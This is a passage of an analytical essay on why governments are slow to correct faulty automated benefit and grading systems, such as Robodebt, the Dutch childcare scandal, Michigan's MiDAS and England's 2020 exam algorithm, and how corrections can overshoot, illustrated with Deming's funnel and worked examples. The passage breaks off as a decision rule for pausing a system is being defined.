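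Some readers seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up her duty to use her own judgement. Those who trusted experts most were harsher on a judge who rejected the advice. An official who keeps a doubtful system running to avoid public criticism may therefore misjudge how much it protects her. But she may care more about her supervisor's opinion than the public's, and the experiments did not test that.

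People can see when a released defendant goes on to do harm, but nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have been harmless if released. If officials mainly fear the mistakes that others can see, they will be too cautious about releasing people, and a better algorithm won't necessarily change that.

### What survey experiments leave out

Most of the evidence on how the public reacts to algorithmic failure comes from people who read a short account online and answered a few questions. Many of Longoni and colleagues' participants earned 35 cents for doing so. Sunstein and Gaffe say it is an open question how algorithm aversion differs between hypothetical situations and real life.

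The difference could be large for an agency. Its staff can read case files and ask the supplier what changed, and several people usually have to agree before they switch off a system. Discussion might correct or spread one person's overreaction. We can't use a rating half a point higher on a seven-point scale to predict how many more systems agencies would suspend.

The officials in the Allegheny County and Fribourg studies were handling real cases, but they were deciding how to treat individual people while the software stayed in use. Other people had the power to repair or stop the software, and neither study shows how they would have responded to the same signs of error.

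## Why serious faults go uncorrected

Caseworkers in Allegheny County and Fribourg could set the software aside in individual cases, but they had to rely on others to repair it. A warning leads to a repair when someone who can change the system receives it, believes it and accepts the problem as theirs. New Zealand's benefits ministry received warnings but did not believe them. Staff reported for three months that pensioners were losing their winter payment, and were told each time that the system was working as intended.

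A chain like this often fails even when each step works fairly well. If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, only 41% of warnings lead to action. Three independent warnings would raise the chance that at least one leads to action to 79%. The real increase is smaller because warnings about the same system usually go to the same person, and someone who dismissed the first will probably dismiss the third.

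### How Robodebt produced false debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later called Robodebt, to recover money it thought it had overpaid to people on benefits. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the court judgment approving the latest compensation, describes how the scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the two differed, the person had to explain why or owe a debt.

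Suppose that a student works for half the year, earning A$1,800 a fortnight, and then claims benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$1,800 | A$0 |
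| Income after averaging | A$900 | A$900 |
| Correct benefit | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$100 |

The student reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The averaged income makes it look as if she received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,200.

Averaging gives the right answer for somebody whose pay never changes. People without standard full-time work were unlikely to have such steady pay, according to an Austaxpolicy article that draws on a report for the official inquiry. Students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

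The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money. When officials recalculated the debts using proper evidence, some were at least as large as the amount already collected. The scheme had no lawful way to distinguish people who owed money from the student. It used no machine learning that might have made the mistake hard to find, and anyone who knew how the benefit worked could have found it with a calculator.

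### The warnings about Robodebt

Some people found the fault before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. Policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need new legislation.

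By 3 March the warning was gone. The proposal prepared for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed and that the method of assessing income would not change. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later concluded that Morrison should have asked why the advice had apparently been reversed, and that by not asking he allowed Cabinet to be misled. In 2014 the lawyers had only expressed concern about an idea, which was a reason to ask for a firm opinion rather than to drop the idea. But nobody who knew of the warning and could have stopped the proposal insisted on an answer.

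The next opportunity to correct the scheme came after it had expanded. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that the public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016. The royal commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017. Instead, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power. This made complaints less credible when the government could have learned the most from them.

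The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, also opened an inquiry in early 2017. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the social services department, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry. An investigator's power to demand records is much less useful if officials give misleading answers.

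Meanwhile, tribunals were ruling that averaging could not establish a debt. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, made several such rulings in 2017. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the human services department neither appealed them nor changed its practice. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. By not appealing, the department kept the reasoning private and went on sending letters to people who had never heard of the rulings.

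In 2018 the new head of the human services department raised doubts with the department's chief lawyer about whether the scheme was lawful. In August that year, an outside law firm gave the social services department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department did not have it finalised. The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

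### Robodebt's aftermath

The first class action over Robodebt ended in 2021 with a settlement of A$112 million. The government set up a royal commission the following year, and its report made 57 recommendations (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement issued the day the report was delivered, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its description of the scheme as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

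The inquiry also released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported the more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two claimants sought to reopen the settlement, and the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation, over four times the original amount. The Federal Court approved this in June 2026.

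About 116,000 people had registered by March. Most can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment if they lost more. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. Individual payments should start in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion. This includes A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts, about A$1 billion of which the government had never collected. Refunds and compensation therefore come to about A$1.3 billion in cash, before legal and administrative costs. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

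The royal commission referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the NACC initially refused to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. It agreed to investigate after its inspector faulted how it had made that decision. In March 2026 it found that two of the six, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled social services officials while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption.

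The commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions made to its investigators cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial. The attorney-general has since said all investigations arising from the inquiry are complete, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle up with the tax authority after the year ends. For more than a decade, the authority demanded full repayment, often of tens of thousands of euros, from families who had made a small mistake or couldn't produce a receipt. The debts were so large because of how officials and judges read the law, although the authority did use an algorithm and people often describe this as a scandal about one.

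Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year and the benefit covers 80% of it. The parents receive €12,000 and must pay the other €3,000 themselves, but they can prove only €2,500 of it. On a proportionate reading, they have shown costs of €14,500 and are entitled to 80% of that, or €11,600, so they owe €400. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they had not met the conditions for the benefit and owed the full €12,000. If officials also decided that the mistake was deliberate or grossly negligent, the parents could not repay in affordable instalments.

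The tax authority used the algorithm, a risk model, from 2013 to 2019. The model learned from past applications to estimate how likely new ones were to contain errors, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave non-citizens higher scores, and that staff received no explanation for high scores. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

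Officials also chose families without the model. An anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of all the parents who used a suspect one. In the best-known case, it stopped benefits for about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. Officials assumed, as a rule of thumb, that about 80% of the parents in such a group were guilty and 20% innocent. A wrong assumption about the base rate could do as much damage as a bad model.

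The model helped determine who was harmed, but the severity of the harm depended largely on the recovery rules. The families in Eindhoven would still have lost everything without the model. Under a proportionate law, a parent in the example whom the model flagged would have faced an intrusive check and a bill for €400. The discrimination would have remained, because non-citizens would still have gone through more checks than citizens.

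In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The national ombudsman recommended compensation for many of the same families in August 2017, but the authority continued to fight parents in court. Journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, spent the next two years extracting information from the government.

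Officials could say that the law left them no choice, and for years the highest administrative court agreed. In October 2019 the court accepted a proportionate calculation, although parliament had not changed the relevant law. The strict reading had therefore been at least partly a choice, but each institution could attribute it to another. The tax authority relied on the court, and the court deferred to what it believed parliament intended.

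*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law*, warned that the same thing could happen again.

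Redress has been slow, partly because the government must reconstruct each family's losses. It promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied, and officials had recognised roughly 40,000. The government then expected to keep handling claims for additional losses into 2027.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan introduced its unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, in October 2013. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. It sometimes spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt. People found guilty had to repay the money plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

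Many of the accused didn't know they had anything to dispute until the state seized a tax refund or part of their wages, because the agency had sent questionnaires to online accounts they had stopped checking after they found work. The agency ended fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after claimants sued. It then reviewed 22,427 of those findings and reversed 93%. A fuller review in 2017 also covered cases in which staff had played some part.

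| How the agency reached the finding | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages are shares of fraud findings, so they don't mean the software misjudged 85% or 93% of unemployment claims. A reversal also doesn't prove that a person owed nothing, since someone can be overpaid because of an honest mistake. Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, but the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, so the difference between the rows may reflect the kinds of cases staff handled.

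The system produced automatic findings for nearly two years, and repairing the damage took much longer. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed the victims to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

Money partly explains why officials resisted bad news. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt as part of a budget that already counted the savings, so stopping it later would have left a gap for a minister to fill. The Dutch authority had likewise expected tougher fraud controls to pay for themselves, and in Michigan the penalties went into a fund that helped to run the unemployment agency. This doesn't mean that officials wanted false debts, but an agency that measures success by the money it claims will count a false debt as a success until somebody challenges it.

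All three systems also required accused people to prove the accusation wrong. That is unfair to someone who no longer has payslips from five years earlier, and it also distorts the agency's evidence about its own accuracy. Suppose an agency sends letters to 2,000 people who owe money and 8,000 who don't, and 40% of each group never replies. If the agency judges every reply correctly but treats silence as an admission, it will record 2,000 real debts and 3,200 false ones. It will conclude that 52% of its letters uncovered a debt, when the true share is 20%, and an official who relied on that figure would have good reason to disbelieve the complaints.

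People who object may get their money back without anyone correcting the system. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated her debt as zero before the court could rule. Other people still owed debts based on the same arithmetic. Settling quickly is often the right way to treat a claimant, but it delays a fix to the system unless someone records why the agency gave in and looks for other people in the same position.

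Contractors can make the problem harder to see. In 2017 the human services department hired the consultancy PwC to help with Robodebt's operational problems. PwC received nearly A$1 million but never delivered a final report, so there was no finished document that anyone had to answer. Software suppliers may also have little reason to correct errors if their customers bear the consequences, as happened in Arkansas.

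Legal doubts are especially easy to keep inside government because its lawyers normally advise in confidence. They may be less frank if they expect their advice to be published. But confidentiality also meant that the claimants in Australia's first class action had to settle without documents that later transformed their case, and that Dutch parents went to court without knowing about Palmen's memo. Advice that a system may be unlawful is more serious than a statistical warning because, if the advice is right, the fault affects every decision made by that method.

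### How organisations abandon algorithms

Three notorious cases can suggest causes of delay but can't show how common those causes are. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) compared 40 systems that critics had campaigned against or that their owners had abandoned. They found the systems by searching research papers and databases of AI incidents and by consulting experts. The systems ranged from chatbots to facial recognition, and 16 of the campaigns took place outside the United States. For each case, the researchers built a timeline from public documents and looked for recurring kinds of events.

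Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the end of 2023. Campaigns tended to pass through six phases, though not always in order. People discovered the system or its harms, gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner. The owner or a higher authority then decided what to do. If it chose to abandon the system, the last phase was winding the system down and dealing with past harm.

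Most owners who abandoned a system did so voluntarily, and publicity often preceded the decision. About two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about child welfare screening tools, Oregon's human services department decided to drop the one it had used for four years. Owners abandoned consumer products faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. Algorithms that other procedures depended on were harder to remove, because officials needed another way to make the decisions.

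The *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*, which accompanies the paper, gives rough times from the first criticism of a system to its withdrawal. The owners of all four general chatbots withdrew them from the public within a month. Of the six systems listed as ending in court, five took more than a year. The exception was facial recognition on São Paulo's metro, which a judge stopped within a month, but the operator introduced a replacement within the year. The database often records the time only as "1+ year", so the times can't be averaged.

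Arkansas took years to abandon a faulty algorithm. In 2016 the state began using it to set how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid received. One of them was Tammy Dobbs, whose story Longoni and colleagues used in their experiment. One recipient asked the state to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment, but nobody there could explain why hours of care had been cut. Officials resisted, and legal advocates and the press kept up the pressure until a state court invalidated the algorithm. The database dates this to 2018, whereas the paper says abandonment took three years. Officials then had to quickly develop another way to allocate care.

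The state later paid a US$460,000 settlement to three plaintiffs, and the organisation that developed the algorithm paid none of it. Hundreds of other people with similar cuts received nothing. Most owners who abandoned a system already in use likewise did not revisit its past decisions. Britain's exam boards were an exception in 2020, when they withdrew algorithmically adjusted grades after protests and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments.

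Johnson and colleagues recommend telling the public about a system before using it. Missouri did this with a home-care algorithm in 2021, and outside researchers found that it would severely cut care for many people. The state abandoned the algorithm before it affected anyone. The example is persuasive, but a government willing to publish its plans may also be more willing to change them.

The study has weaknesses as a guide to what works. It describes highly visible cases as "significantly more likely" to get a timely response, but it reports no statistical test, and the worst faults may attract both more publicity and faster action. Its account of the Netherlands is also misleading. It describes the €30,000 payments in the childcare scandal as going to families whom an algorithm had falsely accused, but the Dutch system in its database is SyRI, a separate fraud-detection program that a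 court stopped on privacy grounds.

The selection of cases matters even more, because the researchers could include only public disputes with enough documents to reconstruct them. Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS is among the 40. A faulty rule that an agency repaired within a week, before any journalist heard about it, would almost certainly be missing too. The study therefore can't show what share of faults go uncorrected or how long a typical correction takes.

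## How corrections overshoot

An agency that acts on a warning can still do harm by correcting too much. Deming illustrated this with a marble and a funnel. In the Deming Institute's description, someone drops the marble through the funnel onto a paper target, and it stops in a slightly different place each time. Deming called it "tampering" to adjust the funnel without first studying why the marble's position varies.

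### Deming's funnel

Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* quotes four rules from Deming's 1986 book for aiming a funnel that drops marbles at a target. Rule 1 is to leave the funnel over the target. Rule 2 is to move it after each drop by the full size of the miss, in the opposite direction. If the marble stops 3 cm to the right of the target, the funnel moves 3 cm to the left.

Rule 2 makes sense if the funnel was badly aimed, but not if the funnel was over the target and the miss was due to chance. Let ε₁, ε₂, … be independent chance errors with variance σ². The first marble lands at ε₁, so the funnel moves to −ε₁, and the second marble lands at ε₂ − ε₁. The funnel then moves to −ε₂, and the third marble lands at ε₃ − ε₂. From the second drop on, each marble's position is the difference of two independent errors. The variances of independent errors add, so the position has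 variance 2σ², twice what it would be if nobody had touched the funnel.

A more cautious person might correct only a fraction λ of each miss. If the funnel is at position *a* and the marble lands at *a* + ε, the funnel's next position is

*a* − λ(*a* + ε) = (1 − λ)*a* − λε.

After many drops, the variance of the funnel's position settles at a value *V* that satisfies *V* = (1 − λ)²*V* + λ²σ². Solving this gives *V* = λσ²/(2 − λ). Each drop adds a new error with variance σ², so the variance of the marble's position is

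*V* + σ² = 2σ²/(2 − λ).

Small corrections add little variance, but they remove a real fault slowly. If somebody knocks the funnel off target, each correction removes on average a fraction λ of the remaining shift, so (1 − λ)^*k* of the original shift is left after *k* corrections.

| Fraction corrected (λ) | Increase in variance | Real shift left after five corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
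| 0.2 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 300% | 3%, on the other side |

In the last row, somebody moves the funnel by one and a half times each miss (λ = 1.5). The marble then lands on alternating sides of the target before it settles. If λ is 2 or more, it never settles.

The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes a catapult experiment with a similar result. Volunteers aimed for a distance of 80 inches, and their shots varied most when they adjusted the catapult as they saw fit.

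Leaving a system alone isn't always best, however. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that Deming's conditions are uncommon in continuous process industries, where engineers have adjusted processes successfully for decades. Unlike the funnel, many real processes drift when nobody adjusts them.

The best size of correction depends on how much the process drifts. Suppose the true aim moves by a random amount with variance *q* before each drop. The best λ then satisfies λ²/(1 − λ) = *q*/σ², a standard result in control engineering. λ should be about 0.1 if the typical drift is a tenth of the typical chance error, and about 0.6 if the two are equal. An official therefore needs some idea of how often her system changes, information that people neglected in Massey and Wu's experiments.

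Rule 4 is to place the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped. Reshef notes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that the marble then gets further and further from the target. A benefits office could drift in the same way if each new caseworker learned the rules only by copying the previous one.

### Moving a threshold after every scandal

An agency can tamper with a risk threshold much as Deming's volunteers could with the funnel. Suppose an agency accepts an average of 500 wrong flags a month. If the errors are independent, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 22. Suppose newspapers take an interest only when the count passes 545. This happens by chance about once every three or four years, and the count in those months averages 553.

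The minister responds by raising the threshold enough to remove the whole excess of 53. On average, the next month has 447 wrong flags, so the new threshold appears to have prevented 106. But half of that fall would have happened anyway, because a month this bad is usually followed by an ordinary one. The agency now lets through more ineligible claims than it intended, and will keep doing so until someone changes the threshold again.

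A newspaper story about missed fraud could then push the threshold back down. Claimants with identical scores would be treated differently depending on which scandal came last. Because people notice only the worst months, the agency would never learn that the original threshold had been sound.

In the Netherlands, one overcorrection began as a response to real fraud. In 2013, after reports that gangs were bringing Bulgarians to the country to claim benefits they weren't entitled to, parliament demanded tougher action. The tax authority set up the anti-fraud team that later stopped the benefits of hundreds of families in Eindhoven. Technical corrections can overshoot too. After Amsterdam reweighted its model to reduce bias, the model became biased in the opposite direction.

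### England's exam grades in 2020

Withdrawing a system is a more drastic correction than moving its threshold, and officials often do it without comparing the system with its replacement. The British government did this in August 2020 with the algorithm used to grade England's exams.

The government had cancelled exams that spring because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have received and to rank the students in each subject. It expected the estimates to be generous, so for most classes it set grades with a statistical model that used the teachers' rankings but not their estimates.

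The model worked out what share of a school's students should get each grade. In simplified form, the share was

*c* + *r*(*q* − *p*).

Here *c* is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. The term *q* − *p* adjusts for ability, where *q* is the share expected from this year's students, given their earlier exam results, and *p* is the share expected from the school's previous students. *r* is the fraction of this year's students with earlier results on record.

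Suppose 10% of a school's students used to get an A in a subject, *q* is 25%, *p* is 20% and *r* is 0.8. The model gives an A to 14% of this year's class of 50, or seven students. The student teachers ranked eighth gets a B, however good her work was. An exceptional student at a school with a poor record was especially likely to get too low a grade.

Class size made this worse. The model was unreliable for small groups, so Ofqual relied fully on teachers' grades for the smallest classes and partly on them for slightly larger ones. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points in comprehensives, the ordinary state secondary schools.

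When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 students, the model predicted the exact grade about 60% of the time. That figure was probably optimistic, because the test ranked students by their real exam marks instead of by teachers' judgement.

Students received their A-level grades, which decide most university places, on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%. Students, who could appeal only through their schools, protested. On 17 August the government announced that every student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade. The table combines England, Wales and Northern Ireland, which all switched to teachers' grades.

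| A-level results | Share of grades at A or A* |
|---|---|
| 2019, exams | 25% |
| 13 August 2020, after statistical adjustment | 28% |
| 2020, after the reversal | 39% |
| 2021, teachers' grades | 45% |
| 2022, exams | 36% |
| 2023, exams | 27% |

Students gained most if their teachers had given them high grades that the model lowered. Students with cautious teachers gained less, even if their work was just as good. In a later survey, Jake Anders and colleagues found that students with graduate parents were more likely to have benefited from the switch than otherwise similar students. Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence that either set of grades was systematically biased against disadvantaged students. Both findings can be true, because an average across all students can hide a smaller effect among those whose grades changed.

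The reversal also affected people who had not complained. Selective universities had to honour more offers than planned, and some students had already given up their first choice by the time their grades rose. Employers and universities can no longer easily compare a 2020 grade with one from 2019.

Nobody can say which set of grades was more accurate, because the students never sat the exams. There was reason to doubt the teachers' grades. In 2016, Gill Wyness found that only 16% of university applicants had achieved the grades their teachers predicted across their best three A-levels, and most had done worse. But those predictions served a different purpose, and teachers may have taken more care in 2020.

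Part of the case for the reversal is that schools had too little time to appeal each doubtful grade properly. The model had lowered about 280,000 grades, and universities were going to fill their places within weeks. A student could lose a university place over a wrong grade, whereas the harm from generous grades was spread over many people. It was also hard to defend giving teachers' grades to small private classes but not to large state ones. Redden and Grant's *Learning from cancelled systems* describes the case as exposing many of the deepest concerns about bias in algorithms.

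The government discarded the whole model, including the part that kept grades comparable between schools, and grades did not return to near their old level until 2023. This was a real drawback, but by 17 August the government probably had no better option that it could carry out in time. In the spring, ministers could still have tested individual cases and made a smaller correction. The Royal Statistical Society had offered expert help in April, and a parliamentary committee warned in July that the model might treat some groups unfairly.

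### Defining a proportionate response

The English case is hard to classify as an overreaction or an underreaction because doing so requires agreement on what a proportionate response would have been. Maor's *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* defines an overreaction as a policy that imposes costs without producing offsetting benefits, and an underreaction as one whose net benefit is smaller than that of an alternative.

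These definitions can give odd results. Suppose an agency can either repair a system or withdraw it, and the costs and benefits can be measured on one scale.

| Response | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Withdrawal | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Withdrawal is a larger and worse response than repair. But its benefits exceed its costs, so it is not an overreaction under the first definition, and its net benefit is smaller than repair's, so it counts as an underreaction under the second. It makes more sense to compare the extra benefit of withdrawal with its extra cost. Going from repair to withdrawal adds 20 of benefit and 50 of cost, so withdrawal goes too far.

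Real officials rarely have such numbers, and people disagree about what belongs in them. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines overreaction partly by perceived costs and benefits, and concludes that it is both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation. In England, a student whose grade rose saw the reversal as the end of an injustice, while a university with too many students saw it as a burden. More data could have shown how many extra students universities had to fit in, but not how much that should count against the injustice.

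Maor also argues that a deliberate overreaction can succeed. His example is the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks lent freely to stop a panic and the US Congress authorised $700 billion to support the banks. Congress later cut this to $475 billion. He argues in *Policy Over- and Underreaction* that proportionate policy should not always be a political leader's ultimate aim.

He says that to show a disproportionate response was deliberate, scholars need evidence that officials saw it as disproportionate, designed it that way and debated it carefully. The English reversal looks more like a retreat under pressure than a deliberately disproportionate response, since the education secretary had ruled out a U-turn only two days earlier.

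Deliberate overreaction may be justified when a half-measure would fail, as it might in a bank run. But problems in a benefits system are not usually like a bank run, and a minister may benefit from looking decisive even if the withdrawal harms claimants. *Disproportionate policy response* acknowledges that researchers have paid little attention to how over- and underreactions affect the public. So officials can use the theory to describe their choices, but not to determine which one will do less harm.

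### Finland's abandoned fraud pilot

An agency can also over-correct by avoiding a system that has not failed. Until autumn 2025, Kela, Finland's national benefits agency, tested AI that searched its files for anomalies. Staff would have decided what to do about each one. Kela ended the pilot because courts had not yet settled whether such searches were lawful and it did not want to be the first to test the limits of the law, according to Demokraatti's *Yle* (2026), a summary of a 27 March report by the public broadcaster Yle.

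The potential gain was small compared with Kela's budget. Demokraatti's *Kela* (2026) reports that the agency recorded 1,017 cases of suspected fraud in 2025, worth about €7.2 million, or 43 cents in every €1,000 it paid out. Even if the AI had doubled the amount of fraud Kela found, it would have uncovered only about €7 million more. Demokraatti's *Ministeriö* (2026) reports that Kela recovered €110 million in wrong payments in 2025. These include honest mistakes, so better information about applicants may save more money than better fraud detection.

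The 43-cent figure includes only suspected fraud that Kela followed up, so it doesn't measure how much went undetected. The pilot could have helped estimate that amount. Ending it early protected people from wrongful suspicion, but it also meant that Kela learned less about its own errors.

Kela also had reason to expect trouble. Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Newsweek in plain Finnish* (2026), an English version of Yle's simplified news bulletin, reports that Sweden had stopped a similar system because it targeted people on unfair grounds such as gender or ethnic background. Computer Weekly reports that in Britain, an internal assessment of a model for selecting benefit claims found statistically significant disparities. Both systems did much the same job as Kela's, so their problems were relevant to it. Without that similarity, dismissing Kela's system because others had failed would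 be algorithmic transference.

Kela was prudent to stop the pilot if it intended to find out whether the pilot was lawful. A court defeat could have forced the agency to reopen many cases, and it lost little by waiting. The pause becomes over-caution if the question is never settled. If every agency waits for another to go first, the courts will never have a case to decide. Kela could ask parliament for a clear rule. It could also test the software on closed cases without acting on the results, although it would need a lawful basis for that too.

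The government has since proposed giving Kela more direct access to information from banks. Kela (2026) says the changes would take effect in September 2026 and March 2027 if parliament approved them. They concern what information Kela can obtain, so they may not settle how Kela can use AI to search that information.

Kela was cautious, but it did not reject AI or automation altogether. Demokraatti reports that it has introduced software that detects possible forgeries in the documents customers submit. Kela also makes routine decisions automatically, though it says it uses no machine learning for these.

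### Counting cancelled systems

Finland's decision was not unusual. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Researchers at the Data Justice Lab in Britain compiled the list, mostly in 2020, by asking experts for examples and searching news reports and official documents.

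Governments stopped three of the systems during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums. Many of these covered facial recognition, which some of the affected police forces may already have tried. More than half of the 61 cases were in policing and law.

| Reason for stopping | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials' concerns about effectiveness | 31 |
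| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

The reasons add up to 147 because most systems had more than one. "Legal action" includes nine cases in which city councils passed bans, so it does not mean that courts ruled against 19 systems.

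The study helps explain how governments come to stop using algorithms, but its count of cancellations can't show whether they were right to. Suppose governments run 1,000 systems, of which 100 have serious faults. A researcher would count 95 cancellations whether they cancelled 90 faulty systems and five sound ones, or 50 faulty systems and 45 sound ones. The first outcome would be good, but in the second, governments would have missed half the faulty systems, and almost half of their cancellations would have been false alarms.

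The reasons officials give for cancelling a system don't show whether the decision was right either. An official who says a system was ineffective may have compared it with the alternative, or she may have wanted to end bad publicity. Judging a cancellation requires knowing what replaced the system and whether people fared better afterwards. The German state of Baden-Württemberg came closer to this than most when it commissioned an independent review of a predictive policing trial and used the findings in deciding against the system.

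Redden and colleagues say that cancelling a system after a pilot can be a good outcome, and they are more worried by systems that go live without proper testing. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, they also recommend that whoever introduces a system should have to show that it works, and that governments should identify "no go" areas where the public finds automation unacceptable. The second recommendation implies that governments should scrap some systems whatever their error rate.

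### Withdrawing a system on principle

One argument is that an authority should not let a system make a decision that the authority can't justify to the person affected, even if the system makes fewer mistakes than a person would. On this view, an authority that stops someone's benefit owes her a reason she can check and dispute. The system's average accuracy isn't such a reason, because it describes how other people's cases turned out.

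Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, connected this to transparency. In a passage that Redden and colleagues quote, he argued that people's rights to contest a system's decisions are "illusory" when they don't know that it exists or how it works. Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* quotes experts with a similar objection to the automatic suspension of Universal Credit. They opposed that use of AI outright, so a lower error rate would not have satisfied them.

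Letting people contest decisions can also reduce errors. Suppose software wrongly refuses 10% of applicants, and none of them can find out why. Caseworkers wrongly refuse 15% but explain their reasons, and appeals correct half of these mistakes. After appeals, 7.5% of applicants are still wrongly refused, compared with 10% under the software.

One reply is that the human judgement that replaces an algorithm may be no easier to contest. A caseworker who relies on instinct can write down a plausible reason that had little to do with her decision. In England, a student who thought her teacher had underrated her would also have struggled to challenge the teacher's judgement. Banning opaque software would not protect people's right to a reason if opaque human decisions were still accepted.

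The other reply is that people failed by a worse system also have claims on the authority. If withdrawing a child protection tool causes staff to miss more children in danger, those children can reasonably ask why someone else's right to an explanation mattered more. A defender of the principle can answer that the authority should find an explainable way to protect them, but one may not exist yet.

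Much of this conflict disappears if the software only selects cases and an official decides each one from evidence she can state, because the person affected can then dispute her reasons. This holds only if the official actually reviews the evidence and the selection itself isn't discriminatory. The principle is most persuasive when a system's output directly takes something away from someone, as an automatic suspension does.

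England's grades were of this kind, although the model was not secret by the time students received them. Ofqual published a long technical report the same day, and a student could in principle have followed the calculation. She would have learned how previous students at her school had performed, but she couldn't dispute those results and they were not evidence about her own work. That was a good reason to withdraw the grades even if the teachers' grades were no more accurate.

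## Weighing the harm of waiting against the harm of acting

England's ministers had to decide about the exam grades within days, without knowing which set was more accurate. An official who suspects a fault in a system is usually in the same position. Waiting is also a decision, because a faulty system keeps harming people in the meantime. She can still estimate how much harm to expect from waiting and from acting.

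### The rule

Suppose she is deciding whether to pause a system for the coming week. Let

- π be the probability that the system has a fault,
- *H* be the harm the fault would do in a week,
- *R* be the share of that harm a pause would prevent, and
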